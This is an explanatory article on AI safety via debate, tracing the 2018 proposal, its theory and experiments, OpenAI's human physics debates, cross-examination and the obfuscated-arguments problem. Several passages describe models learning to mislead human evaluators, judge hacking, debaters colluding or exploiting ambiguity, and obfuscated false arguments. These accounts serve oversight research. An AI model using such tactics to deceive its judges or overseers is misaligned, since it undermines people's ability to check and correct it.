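# AI safety via debate and its shelving and revival, 2018 to 2026

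## The 2018 proposal and how debate is meant to work

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check. Two copies of a system argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict serves as the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who could not find the right answer alone might still tell which of two well-matched opponents was defending it.

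Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which aims to give AI systems accurate supervision on tasks their supervisors cannot check unaided. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain that if developers want to keep steering AI systems with human feedback, that feedback has to stay accurate even after the systems pass expert level. OpenAI tested debate with people in 2019 and 2020, and its researchers then described a flaw they could not fix. Little happened for about two years. From 2023 researchers took the idea up again, now with language models that could argue in plain English, and by 2026 a group at Google DeepMind had trained a capable model using debate.

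### Why human feedback runs out

The standard way to teach a language model what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one.

Irving and colleagues describe three levels of task. At the first, a person can do the task and the system can learn by imitation, for instance to name what is in a photograph. At the second, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. Few people could work out the motor commands for a robot's backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. At the third, the person cannot judge even the finished answer, because it is too long or strange to follow or because its flaw is too subtle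 to notice. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, gives as examples an agent that works in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

At that level, training still rewards whatever the person approves of, but approval is no longer a reliable sign of correctness. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that models will then learn merely to sound truthful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence of this. Training with human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers by 9.4% on a question-answering task and 14.3% on a programming task, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators made more mistakes judging the model after this training than before, and they grew more confident in some of the wrong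 answers. Training with a better reward instead raised correctness and made the model mislead people far less often, which points to the faulty reward as the cause.

In debate, AI helps with the supervision. If a person cannot see what is wrong with an answer, a second system can point out the flaw. The person may then be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so the first system can point out flaws in the objection, and so on. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that these explanations of explanations had long struck him as ridiculous epicycles. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, changed his mind. If every layer looks for flaws in the layer below, the process becomes a two-player game, and machine learning had just turned out to be very good at such games. Debate also grew out of amplification,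 Christiano's proposal in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and a model learns from the reassembled answers. In debate, an opponent picks the sub-question that matters, which helps when the person would never have thought to ask it.

### The rules of the game

The basic version has two debaters, whom the authors call Alice and Bob, and runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
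2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. A typical instruction reads: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

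The running example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped the debate at this point would choose it. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

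Some of these rules differ from those of ordinary debate. If Alice had answered the case for Bali with "no, Hawaii", she would have lost immediately, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who switches arguments concedes. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas a competitive debater is penalized for every point left unanswered. Both rules keep the exchange on a single line of argument. In this original design, both debaters may give the same true answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer (the honest debater) and the other a wrong one (the dishonest debater) instead, because they want to learn whether lying is a winning strategy.

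The proposal depends on its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that claim holds, the authors also hope for three things, each of which could fail separately. The first is that at every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

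The model trains through self-play, competing against copies of itself as AlphaGo's successors did, so its opponent is always about equally strong. People are too slow to judge every debate, so a second model would learn to predict human verdicts and judge most debates instead.

After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer without a debate. The debates have already had their effect, because a model whose false answers keep losing to a capable opponent earns more reward by opening with true ones. Irving also described slower ways to use the finished system, such as simulating a thousand debates on a question to make the answer more reliable, or having the user judge a few in person to learn what the answer depends on.

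Debate is therefore a proposal about training, although many of the experiments on it involve no training. In these experiments, researchers have existing models argue and measure how often a judge picks the right side. Such inference-only debates require less compute and test whether argument helps the judge, which the method depends on. They don't show how debaters would change after thousands of rounds of reward for winning. Kenton and colleagues, whose own study was inference-only, note that the theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only once training on the judge's signal has converged.

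### How one line of argument can stand for all of them

The mathematical case for debate uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the questions that such an algorithm can answer. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that such an algorithm can check, even if the proofs are very hard to find, as with a large sudoku. PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes P and NP, as well as questions about perfect play in any board game of limited length.

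Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which takes a question q and any statements the debaters have made, and returns true or false. In the table, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every statement y".

| Statements before the verdict | What the verdict settles | Class of questions | Corresponding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P | imitation of the person |
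| one | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | a person scores the answer |
| two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP | answer and objection |
| a number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | full debate |

In the third row, Alice has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further statement adds one more alternation, and if the debate's length can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. All the extra power comes from the debaters' choice of what to show the judge, whose own abilities stay the same.

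Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules require her to split her count, so she claims four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges the false half, and Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob picks the second pair, Alice says that 15 is the prime, and the judge refutes this by dividing 15 by three. A false total always leaves at least one false half, so a competent Bob can trace the error to a single number. If Alice had claimed six and split her count truthfully, Bob would have had no false half to challenge.

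Sixteen numbers take four halvings, and a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes a hundred. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether one number is prime. Each round narrows the dispute until it reaches a sub-claim that the judge can assess, a process later authors call recursion. "AI safety via debate" compares this to Go. The right first move depends on the enormous tree of all possible games, but a novice who watches two strong players finish one game can count the score. That game is evidence about the rest of the tree because strong players would have played a better line if they had found one. A game between weak players provides very little evidence about it.

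The argument needs optimal play, which can take a lot of computation. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false. For primes up to n binary digits, the best algorithm the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ when n = 200. The judge's work grows much more slowly, and the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. Without it, Bob may not find the error, and Alice's false count would go unrefuted. OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 that honest debaters get stuck in this way, and theorists have since looked for protocols that don't assume unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) began this work with protocols in which the honest debater can win within limited computing time.

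Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn.

### The test on handwritten digits

In 2018 no language model could hold a debate, so the paper's one experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The authors first trained a neural network, the judge, to name the digit from randomly chosen nonzero pixels, six in one version and four in the other. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The authors then froze the judge.

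Both debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They declared their digits at the start, then took turns uncovering one nonzero pixel each until the judge network had its six or four pixels. The debater whose digit the network scored higher won. Neither could misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to uncover. In an example from OpenAI, the liar uncovers the curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it pass for a 6, and the honest debater responds by uncovering pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

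Both debaters in this experiment chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, without any learning. The search played out 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely. The rules favored the liar, which tried all nine false digits on each image and won if any of them fooled the judge. In a variant that was harder for the honest debater, the liar declared no digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

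| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, both committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The judge did much better than on random evidence, even though an adversary chose half of what it saw. Most of the gain depends on making the liar commit to one answer, which gives the honest debater a single claim to refute. Without that rule, with four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the judge was right 51.0% of the time, barely better than with random pixels. Moving second helped in every version. Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. "AI safety via debate" suggests that its rules may be the reason, since the honest debater could reveal ink but could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had some.

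The experiment shows that honesty can have the advantage in a game of this kind when the judge is fixed and both players are near-perfect. OpenAI's explanation is that an image probably contains more pixels that point to the truth than pixels that point convincingly to a lie. The experiment could not settle the main question, whether honesty also has the advantage in ordinary-language arguments, because arguments, unlike pixels, can be false. The debaters also knew more than the judge but did not reason any better. *AI safety via debate* openly replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", and most later experiments with language models did the same. The experiment also did not test debate as a training method. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal study of the conditions under which honesty wins, Kovařík went on to train an image classifier by debate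 in 2019.

### Reasons to worry

The paper devotes more pages to possible problems than to its experiment, and many of those problems concern the judge. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and a debate that follows only one path may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. The authors suggest majority votes among several judges, extra weight for people who prove good at judging, and practice. They also ask whether people can judge disputes about things they do not understand. Suppose two systems disagree over a proof thousands of pages long, and the dispute narrows to one step in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. If both sides accept that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, then a judge who has never heard of a functor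 can still conclude that the free functor is unique. The authors wrote that they expected this example to make readers uneasy.

A sound conclusion may rest on many weak pieces of evidence, none decisive, and a debate that focuses on one of them could miss their combined weight. A debater can instead summarize the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. This works when the total weight is just the sum of the pieces, but the authors were unsure about other cases.

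During training, two honest debaters might forget how to catch lies, which would let one of them return to lying and win for a while. Debating may also take more capacity than answering directly, in which case debate-trained systems would lag behind less safe ones and developers would pass them over. The most common first objection is that rewarding a system for being convincing sounds like training it to deceive. Giving both debaters a bonus when both behave honestly would make this worse, because nobody has a ready definition of honesty and the two could collude on a shared falsehood. "AI safety via debate" instead relies on competition, which gives each debater a strong incentive to expose the other's lies. It also suggests that short statements make it hard to manipulate a judge outright, but acknowledges that this would not help if the first successful manipulation released a dangerous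 system.

In the interview, Irving also raised a worry, which he called unresolved, that debate may be circular. Debate assumes that judging is easier than debating. If the model that stands in for the human judge must be as capable as a human before training can start, someone has to align that model first, which is the problem debate was meant to solve.

"AI safety via debate" gives the least space to the limits on the debaters' computation, which later did the most damage to the proposal. Its closing list of future work notes that the theory assumes judges who never err and debaters with unlimited computing power, and calls for a more refined model. The section on worries discusses a related problem, debaters who play less than optimally. It expresses the hope that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument without trying to mislead, but describes that hope as far from a solid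 argument.

### The call for experiments on people

Because the weak points were mostly human, "AI safety via debate" proposed experiments with people. OpenAI made an informal start with a website where two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to convince a third, who cannot see it, which animal it shows. Each debater may say anything but can reveal only one pixel. In one example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until the dispute is narrow enough for one pixel to settle. The honest player tended to win.

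Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, distrusted that result. A judge can expose the liar by giving each player fifteen seconds to list details of the picture, which is easy for a truthful person and hard for a liar. An AI system would not have this difficulty, so a win of this kind is not evidence about training one. They proposed that social scientists design careful experiments with human debaters in place of the AI systems, and they set out what a useful task would need. The experimenter must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check. The full proof of the answer should be too long to fit in the debate, since otherwise the debate would be unnecessary.

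Their own trials with experts showed how much the details matter. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater did not learn of the mistake in time to correct it. In the next attempt, they let a judge ask questions. Irving and Askell suspected that debate makes good judges better and biased ones worse, with a threshold of ability in between, but they did not know which side of it people fall on. To find out, OpenAI began a series of debates between people on physics questions in 2019.

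### Terms that the later studies share

Studies test whether debate helps by comparing it with direct answering and consultancy. In direct answering, the judge answers the question without help. In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge without an opponent, and is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it the easier baseline to beat. In the hidden-passage task, the debaters see a whole text and the judge sees only what they quote from it, so the judge knows less than the debaters even when they are equally able. Researchers in all these studies watch for judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors and biases instead of being right.

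### The story in dates

- **2018.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei publish the proposal in May.
- **2019–2020.** Irving and Askell call for social scientists in February 2019. OpenAI runs debates between people and keeps revising the rules.
- **December 2020.** Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe the obfuscated-arguments problem: a dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion whose few errors neither side can locate.
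- **2021–2022.** Work on debate thins out. Two experiments in 2022 with short debates written by people fail to make judges significantly more accurate.
- **2023.** Michael and colleagues, most of them at New York University, find that longer debates between people help judges on the hidden-passage task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras publish their theory of debate with limited computation.
- **2024.** Language models replace the human debaters, with clear gains on the hidden-passage task and mixed results elsewhere. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, train debaters by self-play.
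- **2025.** Theorists propose a new protocol, prover–estimator debate, against obfuscated arguments.
- **2026.** In May, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tie the benefit of inference-only debate to a critic who spots errors better than the judge does. In August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show that a model trained by debate learns to fool its judge less than one trained on the judge's verdict alone. In October, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that debate made human judges more accurate, while weaker models in the judge's seat mostly gained nothing comparable.

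## OpenAI's debates between people on physics questions, 2019 to 2020

The experiments that Irving and Askell had called for began at OpenAI in 2019. No language model could yet argue a case in plain English, so people played the AI systems as well as the judge. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving were the main researchers in the first phase, which ran through the second half of that year under the team name "Reflection-Humans". Barnes and Christiano continued the work in 2020. William Saunders built the web interface, Joe Collman helped design the rules, and several others took part in debates and helped work out why debates went wrong.

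In *Writeup*, their early 2020 account of the first phase, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why people could stand in for machines. A physicist paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has the same reason as an AI system trained on human approval to give lazy or wrong ones. If some set of rules could get honest answers out of a self-interested expert, similar rules might work in training, but if none could, that would be a bad sign for training too.

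Debate also needs fewer people than amplification, a related proposal in which people answer pieces of a larger question. Amplification needs thirty participants for a tree of thirty sub-questions, because none of them may see the whole. A debate needs only three because it follows one path through the tree. Barnes told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that she and Christiano mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems by debate itself. They studied it because a dishonest strategy that won a debate should correspond to a problem in amplification, and debates were far easier to run. She thought Irving took debate more seriously as a method that people would eventually use.

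### Choosing the questions

Two people who understood a problem argued before a judge who did not, one for the correct answer and the other for a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

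The team also tried the hidden-passage task, which New York University researchers later took up. The team preferred physics because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as the judge of a very capable AI system would have to.

Good questions were hard to find. Attentive judges had to get them wrong often and debaters had to get them right reliably, and no single argument could be enough to settle the debate. The team considered a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation for what videos showed, so there was nothing to debate except the video evidence. Other questions caused trouble when someone preparing the dishonest case noticed that the wording did support a different answer. The team also kept formal mathematics to a minimum because they were fairly confident that debate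 would work there.

OpenAI wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

### From crowd workers to in-house debates

In the first, more conventional plan, debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team meant to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy as judges with two baselines. The easier one to beat was accuracy when judges saw only the question (direct answering). The harder one was accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer, which resembles what later researchers called consultancy.

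Crowd workers judging the debates tended to rush, even after screening, so the team switched to better judges, who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

That result changed the team's aim. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage, but they could not see it in their own debates, and a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown it. They adopted the 90% standard and a softer one, that the experimenters and participants should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. Checking the softer standard was also faster than making a statistical comparison. From then on they mostly debated among themselves and their contractors. When the dishonest side won, they tried to state the problem precisely, changed the rules and debated again. If a set of rules held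 up, they planned to attack it with harder questions, outside testers and bounties.

The method was quick, but it produced little that an outsider could check. Neither of the team's two write-ups includes a table of accuracies or reports whether judges ever reached 90%. The same small group wrote the rules, played the debates and decided what had gone wrong, and in at least one debate Barnes argued both sides. She told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what they had done. When the write-ups describe a repair as helpful, the claim is based on the judgement of people who had played many debates, not on measured comparisons.

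### Evasion and structured recursion

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid committing to an answer. In one exchange about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the opponent pretended not to know what "varying" meant, then asked a question of their own to take back control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both people ended up repeating their most persuasive point in slightly different words.

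A more careful judge would not have solved this problem. Barnes gave Filan the example of a layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. However closely the layperson listens, they can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The physicists do know, so the rules should let the debaters choose.

The dishonest debater could also gain by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking this framing did worse than those who built their own case.

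The rules that Barnes and colleagues arrived at by the end of 2019 gave both sides the same jobs and made the debate narrow step by step:

1. Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four short claims, within 250 characters in all.
2. Each then lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
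4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater pick which one, to make the test harder.
5. The debate ends at a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if no challenged objection remains. The judge decides who won the last round, and that settles the whole debate.

The OpenAI team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Judges could then accept anything both sides agreed on and let a single proven lie decide the debate, without weighing two large arguments against each other. The assumption would often be false in training, but the team argued that this would not change the best strategy as long as complete honesty beat every kind of dishonesty. They were less sure that a system could learn that strategy, because if both debaters began by lying, the judge might not reward one for lying a little less.

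### Ambiguity and the iceberg

Once debates narrowed in this way, the dishonest side began to exploit vague wording. A debater with 250 characters cannot define every term, and can later claim to have meant whatever is convenient. The dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has one reading that is true but does not imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. If the opponent challenges X, the debater claims the first reading, and if the opponent challenges the implication, the debater claims the second. This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and falls back on a modest one when challenged.

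The team ran into this problem in a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

In fact the water level does not change when the air escapes. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so losing it makes almost no difference. Suppose the ice weighs 100 kilograms, so it always pushes aside 100 litres of water. At first, 80 litres of ice and 20 litres of the air bubble are below the waterline. Then the air escapes and the ice settles lower, until 100 litres of ice are below the waterline.

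| Litres below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 80 | 100 |
| Air | 20 | 0 |
| Total water pushed aside | 100 | 100 |

"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, whose displacement increases from 80 litres to 100, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement stays at 100. The water spills over only if the total increases. The opponent meant the ice alone when the honest debater disputed that the displacement increased, but the whole object when the honest debater disputed that the water would spill. Each defence sounded reasonable to a judge concentrating on one part of the argument.

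The honest debater could try to describe the switch to the judge, but the description was hard to follow and used up some of the limited character count. Barnes and colleagues thought this might sometimes work but found it unreliable in practice. They expected it to be even less reliable with less familiar ideas, since volume and displacement are fairly easy to grasp.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy of the opponent

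Barnes wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they would need. She first considered having them write all the claims down, but a debate can branch in far too many directions for that. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater who did not know what had happened later in the debate.

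In what the team called cross-examination, a debater may ask a question of up to 200 characters about any earlier statement by the opponent instead of making an argument. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as they were just after writing that statement. The debater may ask it several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

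In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning.

- **The copy says it means only the ice.** The honest debater attacks the last step. The ice can take up more room below the waterline without any increase in the total, so nothing need spill.
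- **The copy says it means the ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that this object sinks lower, because the air does not sink but escapes.
- **The copy refuses to choose.** The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasive answer.

If the copy gives two different answers to the same question, the honest debater can show the judge both. The method depends on the judge punishing evasiveness only when the copy avoids answering, and the team said it hoped judges would do so. They thought a dishonest strategy that could defeat cross-examination would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

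People can't be copied, so the team devised two substitutes for cross-examining a copy of a debater. In one, a debater who receives a surprising answer may go back to the disputed statement, get the opponent to settle its meaning, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could go back repeatedly. In the other, each side has two members. The second leaves the room and later answers for the first, having seen the debate only up to the statement in question. The team had not tried this version when they published their first account, so their practical knowledge of cross-examination came from approximations.

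Language models remove the difficulty. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the same model can answer the question with the later messages deleted from its input. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the technique as letting a debater erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far.

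Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination had no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. The 2018 proposal's case for debate depended on the game's equilibria. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and in self-play the opponent is also a copy. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players. Partners lose unless they make the same move, but they have no way to agree on it in secret. Any reasoning that leads one partner to choose rock is also available to the other pair, who will choose paper.

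### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory. The original design can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but nothing beyond it, because the judge has to be able to read the whole debate. A computer with enough memory to hold one such transcript can work out who would win by trying every possible move in turn and reusing the same memory. This may take an enormous amount of time, but the memory needed stays polynomial.

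NEXP is thought to be a larger class. It contains the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, so a question a hundred symbols long might have a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ lines.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and uses more memory than the judge could read. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about its final state. If each state of the memory were small, the honest debater could ask for the state at the halfway point and continue as in the prime-counting example. But here the dishonest debater can only describe the halfway state vaguely. A huge number of exact states may fit that description and be consistent with the first half of the computation, and a huge number of others with the second half, even though none is consistent with both. This is the same problem as in the iceberg debate,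 but with exponentially many possible meanings instead of two.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent, saved at the start of the debate, for any single bit of the memory at any step of the computation. The copy does not know what has been said since, so its usual answers to all possible questions form a fixed table, which is exponentially long and never written out. The dishonest debater is committed to this table. Because the final claim is false, the table must contain a wrong step, which the honest debater can find by repeatedly halving the computation. The judge then reads the few bits that the step involves. If the dishonest debater changes one of them, the honest debater asks the early copy about that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

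The same reasoning works if the table holds an exponentially long proof instead of a computation. The debater commits to every line and the judge checks one, which is how debate can solve problems in NEXP.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how few bits the judge must read in a related protocol, also called cross-examination. One debater writes out the value of every step in a computation, and the other points to one wrong step. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the step, then three more to check its two inputs and its output.

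Like the PSPACE result, all of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so that the honest one can always find the wrong step.

### Screening judges and looking for liars

In 2020 the team went back to outside judges. In *Debate update* that December, Barnes and Christiano reported that workers recruited through an online service had judged poorly, at least partly because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. The researchers therefore wrote a short screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which kept out people who might already know the answers. This screening made the judges more like the careful non-experts the method assumes, but a good result would have shown little about how randomly chosen judges would perform.

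Debaters sometimes argued over what a physics problem meant instead of how to solve it, so the team added a "question-definer". This was a person who knew about as much physics as a judge and ruled on what the wording meant without seeing the debate or the answer.

They also wanted opponents who would try harder to win, so in August 2020 Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for volunteers to play the dishonest side. The ideal recruit was good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that some dishonest strategy should win. Volunteers would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour. Screened judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes expected the honest side to win if its debater understood the answer and had practised a little. She planned to recruit more people or offer prizes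 if the first volunteers found no weakness in the protocol. Barnes and Christiano's December report gives no win rates for these debates.

### Later changes to the rules

Barnes and Christiano also listed in that report the fixes they had made to the protocol. One dealt with misleading arguments made up entirely of true claims, which left the honest debater no false claim to challenge. The new rules added a meta-debate question to every round about which of the two answers was better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater could use this question to explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion.

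The team also stopped asking whether claims were true, because some sentences, such as "the king of France is bald" when there is no king, are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Instead, debaters gave competing answers to a question, and the judge chose the better one. An uncertain debater could then give a hedged answer and win by showing that the other answer was overconfident.

Hedged answers made debates harder to score. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out true, the dishonest answer looks slightly better. If the judge only names a winner, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the debates, so training would teach debaters to exaggerate.

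The fix was a logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities. A debater's score depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The debater who exaggerates then gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the gains total about 2 points and the losses about 10.6. Training for the highest expected score therefore favours the honest estimate.

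Probabilities can also depend on one another. The honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance would hide this conflict. Under the revised rules, debaters answer each question assuming the opponent's earlier answers are right, so the honest debater gives A a 50% chance and B a 0% chance if A is true.

The last problem was looping. The team had considered choosing at random which debater would pick the next sub-question. A dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever they were chosen, and the debate might never reach a point the judge could understand. The result would be a draw, which worried Barnes and Christiano almost as much as a defeat, because a training method that usually ended in a draw would be useless.

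The researchers responded by making debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will do this. If neither will, the debate ends. If both will, one is chosen at random. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake lies can give up points several times and still gain overall, because reaching the mistake wins back more than was lost. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to reach and loses a little each time.

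The payments work only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. In its first write-up, the team had already said that the next problem to solve was arguments too large for either debater to understand.

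## The obfuscated-arguments problem, December 2020

The OpenAI team first encountered arguments of this size in 2019 and called the difficulty the "long computation problem". Under their rules, the judge had to accept an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore present a very long or confusing argument, claim that it supported the wrong answer, and leave the honest debater to find the flaw. An honest debater who knew the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong had no step to challenge. At the time, Barnes and colleagues worried that the dishonest debater could force a draw. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that a dishonest debater could often build such arguments on purpose, and they had no remedy.

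### Two early cases

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, friction aside, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using the Bernoulli principle, under which a fluid's pressure is lower where it moves faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which should push its water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not identify the faulty step.

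A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but Barnes and colleagues had designed their rules so that judges would not have to compare whole arguments.

Their second case is a variant of the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal. In that game, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. Suppose instead that both debaters can count exactly only within small blocks and have to estimate anything longer. They happen to know the true total for a range of 1,024 blocks, and Alice claims eight primes too many. When she splits her count in half, she adds about four to her estimate for each half. She keeps dividing the surplus this way, and after three halvings each piece is about one too high. From then on, the error is in one half or the other, and Bob can only guess which. It takes ten halvings to reach a single block, and with about eight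 errors among 1,024 blocks, Bob ends up at a false one less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, Alice's claim about the last block is true, and she wins with a false total.

### The problem stated exactly

An obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, has a conclusion that both debaters know is false, but neither debater knows where its flaws are. A small number of flawed steps make it invalid, and it is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find one of them. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one of them is.

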